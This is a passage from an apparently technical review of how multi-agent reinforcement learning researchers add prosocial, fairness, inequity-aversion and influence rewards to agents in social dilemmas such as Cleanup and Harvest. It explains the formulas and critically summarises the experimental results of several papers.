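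In groups of five, making one agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted if the other four played only with that agent, but had little effect if all five played with one another. Coordination was hardest in a weak-link game, where each agent's effort reduces its own reward and the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's benefit. Coordination there remained poor even when all five agents were prosocial.

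Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested four games that unfold over time:

- **Markov Stag Hunt:** two agents on a small grid can pick plants for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 each. An agent that meets the stag alone loses points.
- **Harvest** (unrelated to the commons game of the same name): a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature one gives 2 points to both agents.
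- **Escalation:** the agents earn points by stepping together along a path. If one leaves, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak.
- **Escalation Pong:** both agents earn a point for every hit in the video game Pong. If one misses the ball, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the rally.

Prosocial rewards generally helped pairs coordinate in these games, but making only one agent prosocial helped more in some games than in others. It clearly helped in Harvest, where agents that move at random often come across mature plants, so a selfish agent can easily learn to wait once its partner does. It helped little in the Markov Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent. Early in training, that agent usually meets the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to stay away.

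### Why the result does not carry over to a Prisoner's Dilemma

A prosocial agent's selfish partner does best by joining the hunt in a Stag Hunt, but by defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the prosocial agent's weight on its partner's reward exceeds 1/3, it learns to cooperate and its partner learns to defect. The prosocial agent ends with 0, although it would have earned 1 by staying selfish. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in this way. They advise selfish play even in a Stag Hunt if the partner cannot adapt enough to learn to hunt.

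The outcome can differ if agents can see how altruistic their partners are. Salahshour and Couzin simulated the evolution of such agents. Each agent chose the best reply according to its own weighted sum, but reproduced according to its unweighted payoffs. Some agents evolved to cooperate only with partners that were altruistic enough, so altruists received cooperation in return and altruism could spread.

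This requires that an agent loses more by cooperating with a defector than it gains by exploiting a cooperator. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, both amounts are 1, so the condition is not met. Every agent therefore either always cooperates or always defects, and visible altruism would bring no reward. Two ordinary learning agents also cannot directly see each other's weights.

### Social value orientation

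With a fixed weight, more reward for others is always better. Another approach gives an agent a preferred split between its own reward and theirs. Psychologists call this preference in people social value orientation and express it as an angle. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) lists four bands: competitive below about −12°, individualist from there to 22°, prosocial up to 57° and altruistic above that. The threshold of 18.4° in the table above falls in the individualist band, so cooperation in this Prisoner's Dilemma requires fairly little concern for the partner.

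McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning agents such a preference. They first compute a reward angle from the agent's own reward $r_i$ and the average reward of the others, $\bar r_{-i}$:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

Each agent also has a target angle $\theta^*$. The agent's utility is its own reward minus a penalty for the gap between the two angles:

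$$u_i = r_i - \eta\,|\theta^* - \theta|$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A target of 0° corresponds to the agent receiving all the reward, 45° to equal rewards, and 90° to the other agents receiving all of it.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 4 and the others average 1. Its reward angle is $\arctan(1/4)$, or about 14°. If its target is 45°, the gap is 31°, or 0.54 radians. With a penalty constant of 0.2 and angles in radians, it loses about 0.11 at that step. If the same gap lasted for a 1,000-step episode, the penalty would add up to 108 points, the reward for 108 apples. In the experiments, McKee and colleagues smoothed rewards over time before computing the angle, so that the angle did not jump with every apple.

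The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so rewards of 40 and 10 give the same 14° as 4 and 1. An agent with a target of 45° is also penalized when the others earn more than it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would receive no penalty for mutual defection, since both agents get 1. It would defect against a defector, because cooperating would lower its payoff and create a 45° gap from its target. With a penalty constant above about 1.27, it would still cooperate with a cooperator. The game then resembles a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. A prosocial weight above 1/3 instead makes cooperation better against either partner.

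### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues used these agents to ask whether a group does better if its members differ in how much they care about others. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest whose apples grow in separate patches. In a uniform population, every agent had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In a mixed population, targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. There were 12 uniform and 80 mixed populations for each game. The mean results were:

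| Population | Average target | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
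| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniform populations of altruists had the highest collective return in HarvestPatch but shared it very unequally. Every agent aimed for reward to go to others, but some had to eat apples for the group to earn any. Most agents supported the group, and a few specialised in eating, against their own targets. Collective return does not show this division, so McKee and colleagues also compared the median return. It was higher in mixed populations, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

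They attribute the improvement to diversity, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the medians. Mixed and uniform populations shared only one average target, 45°. At that target, the mixed populations did somewhat better in HarvestPatch, with large variation between runs, and both kinds failed in Cleanup. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, but no uniform population was tested at 75°, so their success may owe more to the target than to the differences between agents. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets seemed to raise the median return slightly in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but it had no significant effect on the median return in Cleanup.

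The targets did change individual agents' behavior. McKee and colleagues studied one successful mixed population in each game. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste and were more likely to go to the river while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch uneaten and kept further away from other agents, which reduced the pressure on any one patch.

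Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, asked whether training with such varied partners prepares an agent for unfamiliar ones. They replaced the angle penalty with the weighted sum in the table of forms, using the other agents' average reward. In their main games, two agents collected "cooperate" and "defect" tokens on a map, then met to receive payoffs from a Stag Hunt, a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, where the worst outcome is for both to defect. Agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° learned clearly different policies, while four selfish agents learned much the same one.

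A new, selfish agent then trained against each set of partners and met unfamiliar ones in a test. The scores run from 0 for the worst agent in a test to 1 for the best, averaged over the tests for each game:

| Game | Trained with varied partners | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |

Varied partners helped only slightly, and only in the Stag Hunt, where the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it did not learn reciprocity from partners with diverse fixed weights. It always defected, because the partners with high angles cooperated whatever it did and it had no reason to cooperate in return.

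### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

The Prisoner's Dilemma threshold of 1/3 also has an interpretation as a contract. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, let agents agree in advance to exchange part of their rewards. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

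This reward exchange moves extrinsic rewards from one agent to another, so their total stays the same. A prosocial weight changes only the agent's own training signal and transfers no reward to its partner.

The self-interest level, $s^*$, is the largest share that agents can keep while the exchange still resolves the dilemma. Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved only if cooperating is every agent's best choice whatever the others do. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 point and keeps $s$ of it. Its partner loses 3 points, of which the defector would have received a share of $1-s$. Cooperation is therefore better when

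$$3(1-s) > s, \quad \text{that is, when } s < \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

If an agent keeps exactly 3/4 of its own reward and receives 1/4 of its partner's, cooperating and defecting both earn 3 points against a cooperator and 1 point against a defector, so neither choice is better. The ratio of the partner's share to the agent's own is the same as with a prosocial weight of 1/3.

The Stag Hunt from the first section has a self-interest level of 2/3, so by this measure agents must exchange more reward there than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is because the definition requires hunting to be the best choice even if the partner forages. In practice, a smaller exchange can still help because it lowers the probability $p^*$ at which an agent starts to hunt.

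The self-interest level falls as groups grow. If each cooperator gives up 1 point and the others divide a gain of 3 between them, the level is $3/(n+2)$ for $n$ agents, or 3/5 for three agents and 3/7 for five. Each of the other agents' rewards still gets 1/3 of the weight on one's own, but there are more agents to count. If the weighted-sum form averages the others' rewards, a 45° angle in a group of five gives each of the other agents only 1/4 of the weight on one's own reward, which is too little for cooperation in this game.

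Equal sharing can also make agents give away more reward than necessary. For example, when agents are arranged in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only the next, each agent needs to transfer reward only to the one whose choices affect it. It can then keep 3/4 of its own reward, regardless of the circle's size. Willis and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds the transfers that maximise the smallest share any agent keeps.

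### Estimating the level by training

Games such as Cleanup and Harvest have no payoff table from which to calculate the level. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate it by training agents. They start with one agent and add others one at a time, without reward exchange, until the full group has learned selfish policies. They then lower the share of their own rewards that agents keep in steps and continue training. If even these agents switch to cooperation, selfish behaviour is probably no longer stable at that share.

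They repeated this with five random seeds and found the share with the highest average collective return. The self-interest level is the largest share whose return was not significantly lower, according to Dunnett's test, a method for comparing several groups with one reference group. Since they tried only certain shares, the result is a range:

| Game (seven agents) | Self-interest level | Equivalent weight on each other agent's reward |
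|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |

In Commons Harvest, the average return rose abruptly, from 295 at a share of 0.33 to 540 at 0.29. In Clean Up, it rose more gradually, from 3,646 at 0.33 to 4,173 at 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25. The p-value for the last step was 0.06, below the paper's cut-off of 0.1 but above the usual 0.05, so the upper end of the range for Clean Up is uncertain.

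In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, exchanging rewards did not help. The group did best when one of the five agents defected, so the game did not meet the paper's definition of a social dilemma. Its designers had meant agents to choose between mushrooms that benefit only the eater and mushrooms that benefit everybody, but the shared mushrooms also spread when eaten, and eating them was worthwhile in the long run even for a selfish agent.

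The estimates also depend on what the agents have already learned. Agents that had first learned the game alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, learned to cooperate at a share slightly above the estimated range, although more slowly. The self-interest level is therefore a cautious setting, meant to lead a group out of selfish behaviour it has already learned.

One recorded Clean Up group shows how exchanging rewards differs from adding a motive. After training, one agent cleaned full-time and harvested no apples, but it received part of the reward from every apple the others ate. If the agents had only put weights on one another's rewards, the cleaner would have earned no reward of its own.

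### Drawbacks and attempts to fix them

An agent can add another's reward to its own only if it knows what that reward is. Mohamed and colleagues object that this information is available in simulations but rarely outside them. Different manufacturers of self-driving cars, for example, have no reason to make their cars report their objectives to one another. They propose that an agent instead estimate the other's reward with a model of its own. Reward exchange also avoids the problem, because each agent simply receives its share, but it requires a currency that all agents value equally and an enforceable agreement.

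The designer must also choose the weight. McKee and colleagues tried several penalty constants and chose 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup, so a setting for one game may not suit another. Measuring the self-interest level avoids guessing the weight but takes many training runs. Agents can also learn the weights themselves. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), agents start out selfish and occasionally make a small change in how they mix their rewards with others'. An agent keeps the change for a random number of training steps, and if its results get worse, it adjusts the mixture in the opposite direction. A penalty discourages it from moving far from selfishness. The method improved results for individuals and groups in several dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Willis and colleagues point out that it can fail to reach the best outcome for the group.

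In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each agent decides how to divide its reward between itself and its neighbours in a network. This method suits games where agents mainly affect those nearby, like the circle above.

The third drawback appears when the weights are high. If all agents learn from the group's total reward, an agent has trouble telling what it contributed. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes how some agents then become complacent, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports that this problem persists in teams of language models. Peysakhovich and Lerer also note that when an agent has little influence on the others' rewards, including them mostly adds noise, which slows learning. If five agents' rewards varied independently and by the same amount,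 a weight of 1 on each of the others would multiply the variance of an agent's training signal by 5, while a weight of 1/3 would multiply it by 1.44.

Results from Willis and colleagues support using the smallest weight on other agents' rewards that works. Among agents that had first learned the game alone, those that kept a share of their own reward equal to the self-interest level did better in both Commons Harvest and Clean Up than those that learned from the group's total reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that a larger stake in its own results makes it easier for an agent to learn what its actions achieve, though they did not test this explanation separately.

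A smaller weight does not ensure that agents divide the work or the reward fairly, since a weighted sum counts a point the same whoever receives it, apart from the weight. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* therefore combines the weighted sum with a preference for equality:

$$u = \left(\alpha\,r_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

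Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the agent's own reward. When $\rho$ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As $\rho$ falls, the smaller of the two rewards counts for more. With equal weights and $\rho = -1$, for example, rewards of 4 and 1 give a utility of 1.6, while rewards of 2.5 each give 2.5. The weighted sum gives 2.5 in both cases. In the experiments, the agents applied the formula to expected future returns instead of single rewards, because two agents that share equally over an episode may eat their apples at different times.

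## Inequity aversion: penalties for being ahead or behind

Inequity aversion reduces an agent's utility when it earns less than others, and also when it earns more. A fixed prosocial weight, by contrast, counts another agent's reward the same whether that agent is better or worse off.

### The Fehr and Schmidt utility

The idea comes from experimental economics. People in laboratory games often share money and pay to punish free riders, yet they act selfishly in competitive markets. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, explained both with one formula. For $N$ players with payoffs $r_1, \ldots, r_N$, player $i$ has the utility

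$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

The second term penalizes a player for earning less than others (disadvantageous inequity aversion), and the third penalizes it for earning more (advantageous inequity aversion). These are usually called envy and guilt, so $\alpha$ is the envy weight here and $\beta$ is the guilt weight. Dividing by $N-1$ averages the gaps, so the penalties don't grow with the size of the group. Each player compares itself with the others but ignores inequality among them.

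With a guilt weight of 0.5, the richer of two players is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the poorer one. With a guilt weight of 1, it would throw a dollar away to reduce its lead. Fehr and Schmidt thought this implausible, so they required the guilt weight to be below 1. They set no upper limit on the envy weight. With an envy weight of 4, the poorer player would give up a dollar to destroy $1.25 of the richer player's money.

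They also assumed that envy is at least as strong as guilt. Later estimates only partly support this. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average envy weight of 0.47 and an average guilt weight of 0.33. The estimates varied widely, and envy was larger in only about 40% of the cases where a study measured both weights.

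For two players, the formula is equivalent to a prosocial weight that depends on which player is ahead. A player that is ahead has the utility $(1-\beta)$ × own + $\beta$ × other's, which is the weighted sum from the previous section with weight $\beta$ on the other's reward. A player that is behind has the utility $(1+\alpha)$ × own − $\alpha$ × other's, so its utility falls as the other's reward rises.

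In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, defecting against a cooperator therefore gives $4 - 4\beta$, while cooperating gives 3, so cooperation is better when the guilt weight $\beta$ exceeds 1/4. Against a defector, cooperating gives $-4\alpha$ and defecting gives 1, so an inequity-averse agent always defects. A guilt weight above 1/4 turns the game into a Stag Hunt, and envy makes an agent need more confidence that its partner will cooperate. With a guilt weight of 0.5 and no envy, an agent cooperates if it believes its partner will cooperate with probability above 1/2. Adding an envy weight of 0.5 raises the threshold to 3/4.

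### One free rider, one punisher

Fehr and Schmidt extended this reasoning to public goods games, where each dollar that a player contributes returns $a$ dollars to every player, including the contributor. Because $a$ is less than 1, contributing costs the individual money, but the group gains. A player whose guilt weight is below $1-a$ never contributes. Fehr and Schmidt proved that if there are more than $a(N-1)/2$ such players among the $N$ in the game, nobody contributes. With five players and a return of 0.4, one such player is enough to stop all contributions, however strong the guilt of the other four, because they would lose too much utility from falling behind.

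The outcome can reverse if players can punish one another after seeing the contributions. Suppose that taking one dollar from another player costs the punisher $c$ dollars. One inequity-averse player can then sustain full contributions from a group of selfish players if its guilt weight is at least $1-a$ and

$$c < \frac{\alpha}{(N-1)(1+\alpha)}.$$

The second condition makes the threat of punishment credible, because an envious player gains more from closing the gap than it loses by punishing. In Cleanup and Harvest, a fine reduces its user's reward by 1 and its target's by 50, so $c$ is 0.02. With that value, an envy weight of about 0.09 would satisfy the condition in a five-player public goods game.

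Experiments with people fit this pattern. In the studies Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of participants contributed nothing in the final round when they could not punish. In an experiment that allowed punishment, about 80% contributed everything.

### Comparing rewards over time

The formula compares payoffs from a single round. In a game such as Cleanup, agents eat apples at different moments, so a step-by-step comparison would treat whichever agent had just eaten as rich and all the others as poor. Hughes and colleagues solved this in 2018 by comparing running sums that fade over time:

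$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is a second constant that controls how quickly old rewards fade. The reward that agent $i$ learns from at step $t$ is then

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t, 0).$$

(The paper's printed equation mistakenly has $e_j$ instead of $e_i$ in the last term. Its one-round version does not have this error.) The agents also observe everyone's running sum at every step, so this design needs as much information about others' rewards as a fixed prosocial weight does.

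Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. Suppose one agent in a group of five has a running sum of 10 and the other four have 2 each. The leader is ahead of each of the others by 8, so a leader with the guilt penalty loses 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 at that step. An agent with a sum of 2 is behind only the leader, so its average gap is 8/4 = 2, and it loses 5 × 2 = 10 if it has the envy penalty.

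A fine would reduce that loss at once. If the envious agent fines the leader, its own sum drops to 1 and the leader's drops to −40. The envious agent is now behind each of the other three agents by 1, for a penalty of 3.75. Including the 1 it loses by issuing the fine, its reward for the step is −4.75 instead of −10, and the leader stays behind for many steps.

These weights aren't directly comparable to the human averages, which look very different, because the penalty applies again at every step until the running sum has faded. If the sum keeps 97% of its value from one step to the next, an extra apple adds about 33 to the gap summed over all later steps. An agent that is ahead of everyone then loses about 0.05 × 33, or 1.7, for an apple worth 1. A guilt weight of 0.05 can therefore have the effect of a weight above 1 in the one-round formula, a range that Fehr and Schmidt ruled out for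 people.

### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues first checked that the penalties produced the expected behaviour in three small games. Two agents sat in separate rooms with apples, and one of them could press a button. Depending on the game, the button moved that agent's remaining apples to the other room, added new apples to a poorer agent's room, or removed apples from a richer agent's room. Selfish agents had no reason to press it in any of the games. Guilty agents gave apples away significantly more often than selfish ones, even when this left them with fewer. Envious agents destroyed the richer agent's apples, although they gained none. Both responses reduce inequality, but destroying apples also leaves fewer in total.

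The main experiments used Cleanup and Harvest with five agents and tested the two penalties separately:

| Penalty | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement, if most of the group has it | Small improvement when all five have it |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one of the five has it |

In Cleanup, groups of guilty agents settled on a division of labour in which two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. These groups achieved a high collective return without fines. Guilt had to be common, though, because free riders in a mixed group could benefit from the guilty agents' work.

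In Harvest, a single envious agent was enough to keep the apples from running out. It fined agents that harvested too much, and they learned to harvest less. The envious agent resembles Fehr and Schmidt's lone punisher, although the agents in Harvest had to discover the strategy by trial and error. The group ate many more apples than selfish agents did, but the fines cancelled much of the gain. Collective return therefore improved far less than apple consumption, which makes this a poor way to protect a resource for a group that cares about its total reward.

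### Why the timing of the penalty matters

Hughes and colleagues explain both successes by credit assignment. The harm from defecting appears late, but the inequity appears much sooner. An agent that eats while others clean gets ahead of them within a few steps, and guilt penalises it at that point. Envy works through other agents. When a defector over-harvests, an envious agent falls behind and so has an immediate reason to fine it. The paper compares the penalties to an "early warning system".

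To test this, the researchers delayed the same penalties, and the benefit disappeared for both guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest. If the penalties had worked only by making defection less rewarding over a whole episode, the delay should have mattered much less. But any penalty is harder to learn from when it arrives late, so the test doesn't show that slow consequences were the only obstacle.

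They also sketched the argument mathematically. Over a short period, let a cooperator earn $c$ per step and a defector $d$, with $d$ greater than $c$. Nobody has yet benefited from the cooperation. If a fraction $s$ of a large group cooperates, guilt lowers a defector's payoff to

$$d - \beta(d-c)s.$$

This falls below $c$ only if $\beta s$ is greater than 1. The formula therefore requires a guilt weight above 1, not just a positive one as in the sketch, because in the short term a cooperating agent only gives up its lead. The running sum can raise the effective weight above 1. At the value of 1.7 from the example above, cooperation is worthwhile once about 60% of the group cooperates. This may partly explain why guilt worked only when many agents had it, because an agent surrounded by defectors isn't ahead of anyone.

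Each penalty failed in the other game for a different reason. In Cleanup, an agent with the guilt penalty can quickly learn that cleaning reduces it, because cleaning produces apples for others to eat. In Harvest, the agent would have to learn the value of doing nothing. Its lead over others also changes constantly with the arrangement of nearby apples, so guilt is a noisy guide to what it should do differently, and it may be penalized for standing in a rich patch rather than for over-harvesting.

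In Cleanup, a fine from an envious agent can discourage free riding without making cleaning more attractive, so an agent that has learned to avoid fines may still never go to the river. In Harvest, keeping away from the agent that hands out fines is enough to leave apples unpicked.

Guilt has failed in some later versions of Cleanup. Inequity-averse agents did not learn effectively in the four-agent version used in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025). In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues tested a variant of inequity aversion that did poorly when agents could see only part of the map. Agents collected no apples without memory and about 400 with it.

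### Adding altruism and looking ahead

Inequity aversion does not reward a larger total, so two agents that both earn nothing incur no penalty. It also compares only running sums of what agents have already earned, so a difference due to luck can trigger a penalty. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* addresses both problems with the utility described at the end of the previous section, which combines altruism with fairness and applies to expected future returns. The paper appeared in July 2026 but uses the format of a 2022 conference, so its experiments may be several years older.

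Most of the experiments used only two agents. In the harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam fails half the time, each agent put a weight of 0.3 on its own return and 0.7 on its partner's. An agent counted as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode. Both of these agents became cleaners in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for inequity-averse agents. In the normal version the difference was smaller, at 6 runs against 3. Agents trained on their own reward or on the group's reward always ended up with one cleaner and one free rider.

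The averages for the harder version were:

| Agents learn from | Collective return per step | Equality of reward | Cleaning actions per step | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Group reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The equality scores run from 0, when one agent has everything or does all the cleaning, to 1, an even split. Inequity-averse agents divided their apples fairly evenly but cleaned no more than selfish ones. According to the paper, the free rider mostly left some apples for its partner instead of helping at the river. Agents that learned from the group's reward cleaned almost as much as those with the combined utility, but one agent did all the cleaning, and the pair produced far fewer apples for the same effort.

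The two preferences had different effects in Cleanup when varied separately. Raising the weight on the partner's return made the agents clean more and share the work more evenly, but at extreme weights both the cleaning and the apples were divided much less equally. A stronger preference for fairness spread the apples and the cleaning more evenly but left the total amount of cleaning about the same.

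Fairness mattered less in Harvest, where two selfish agents strip the map at about the same rate and so already have an equality score of 0.99. The combined utility reached a collective return of 0.72 per step, compared with 0.43 for inequity aversion and 0.49 for selfish agents. Altruism accounted for most of the improvement, and changing the preference for fairness over a wide range made no significant difference. However, the comparison used a single random seed and only two agents, so it is unclear whether the method would work in a group of five. The agents also rarely fined free riders, so the method lacks the enforcement that made envy effective in Harvest.

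### Players with unequal opportunities

A gap in reward is evidence of free riding only if the agents could have earned the same amount. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two prisoners in a Prisoner's Dilemma, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to their sentence whatever the outcome. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator three. Inequity aversion then penalises the cooperator for being ahead, even though the cooperator was exploited.

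The researchers trained agents in unequal versions of two games. In Harvest, five of the ten agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5, so two agents that each ate ten apples would have earned 5 and 15. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners received such large envy penalties that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. An angle-based preference for equal rewards, like the one McKee and colleagues used, also failed because low earners targeted high earners with a beam that removed them from play. This narrowed the gap in reward without protecting any apples.

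The other game, Coins, has two agents and coins in two colours, one for each agent. An agent earns 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Agents cooperate by collecting only their own colour. In the unequal version, one agent earned three times as much per coin as the other, and the penalties changed in proportion. Selfish agents took every coin they could and averaged a return of zero. Inequity aversion helped somewhat, but less for the agent with the higher rewards.

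Demir and colleagues made three changes to the method. First, they place each agent's running sum within the range that this agent has experienced so far in the episode:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{current sum} - \text{lowest so far}}{\text{highest so far} - \text{lowest so far}}$$

First, rescaling gives each agent a score of 1 at its own best level and 0 at its worst, regardless of how much it values an apple. In the prisoners' case, rescaling by the possible sentences gives the defector 1 and the exploited cooperator 0, so the defector incurs the guilt penalty. Second, the designer can multiply each agent's envy and guilt weights by a separate factor, so that agents with more influence on the game face larger penalties. Third, agents get current values from the agents they can see, rather than everyone's running sum at every step. The visible agents also pass on their latest estimates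 for those out of sight.

With all three changes, both agents in Coins learned to collect only their own colour. In Harvest, low earners became active again and agents removed one another from play less often. The changes also helped when agents earned equal rewards but had unequal abilities, such as beams of different widths.

The rescaling removes differences in opportunity, but it can also remove differences caused by mistreatment. If other agents keep one agent away from the apples and its running sum never rises above 2, it scores 1 whenever it reaches 2, just as an agent with a maximum of 20 scores 1 when it reaches 20. The designer must also decide which agents have more influence and how much to raise their weights.

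### Setting the guilt weight from human data

Designers usually choose the weights by trying several values. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) instead took a guilt weight from an experiment with 40 people. Participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes also for a partner. In other rounds, the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

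Guilt has a different meaning here than in the Fehr and Schmidt formula. It is the extra drop in happiness when a partner gets the low outcome from a lottery that the participant chose, compared with one that the partner chose. Who earned more plays no part. Mehta and Shah estimated this extra drop at 1.118 points and used the number as a weight in a similar game for two learning agents. An agent that chooses the lottery has the learning reward

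$$R = \frac{1}{30}\left(r_{\text{own}} - w\,\max(0, \text{EV} - r_{\text{partner}})\right),$$

where EV is the lottery's average payoff, $w$ is the guilt weight and 30 only sets the scale. The outcomes typically lay about 15 above and below the average. The partner gets the low outcome half the time, so choosing the lottery carries an expected penalty of about 7.5 × $w$. At a weight of 1.118, the lottery has to pay about 8.4 more than the safe option on average before the agent does better by choosing it.

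The agents' choices moved toward the human rate as the weight rose:

| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 0.484 |

The calibrated weight gave the closest match, but the evidence that human guilt explains this is weak. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39 and a p-value of 0.44. A 95% interval would run from about −13 to 16, so the data are compatible with no guilt or with a weight many times larger. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not significant and treat it as a starting assumption. They also trained each condition with only one random seed, so the difference between weights of 1 and 1.118 is hard to interpret.

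The weight's units are also a problem. It measures points on a happiness scale per bad outcome, but the agents' reward multiplies it by an amount of money. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would probably have chosen the lottery far more often.

Matching the human rate of safe choices may not require guilt. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, which appears to be the study behind the data, found a significant effect of guilt on happiness in two groups of participants, using its own analysis. But in the group that underwent brain scans, people chose the lottery about as often for themselves alone as for themselves and a partner (p = 0.82). Guilt changed how they felt about bad outcomes without clearly changing what they chose, so ordinary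 caution about risk could account for most of the human rate of 0.484, which the agents nearly matched.

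## Rewards for influencing other agents' actions

An agent earns an influence reward when its action changes another agent's next action, whether or not the change benefits anyone. The reward depends only on what the others do, whereas prosocial weights and inequity aversion require an agent to know what the others earn. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) tested this reward in Cleanup and Harvest and reported large gains in both.

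### Calculating the influence reward

An influencing agent $k$ learns from a weighted sum of two rewards:

$$u_k = \alpha\,r_k + \beta\,c_k$$

Here $r_k$ is its extrinsic reward and $c_k$ its influence reward. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have nothing to do with envy and guilt in this section. The influence of agent $k$ on another agent $j$ takes four steps to calculate:

1. Find the probability of each action that $j$ might take, given what $k$ actually did.
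2. Replace $k$'s action with each of the others it could have taken, keep everything else the same, and find $j$'s probabilities again.
3. Average all these probabilities, giving more weight to the actions that $k$ was more likely to take. The result is $j$'s marginal policy, which describes how $j$ would act without any information about $k$'s choice.
4. Measure the gap between $j$'s probabilities in step 1 and its marginal policy.

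"Everything else" includes $j$'s observations and its network's memory. Otherwise, two agents that reacted to the same apple could appear to influence each other.

The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ over the same actions, it is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero if $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they differ more. With several other agents, $c_k$ is the sum of the divergences for each of them.

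Suppose agent K in Cleanup can either move toward the apple field or stand still, and it moves 20% of the time. Agent J can go to the field or stay at the river, and it usually follows K's lead:

| K's action | J goes to the field | J stays at the river | K's influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
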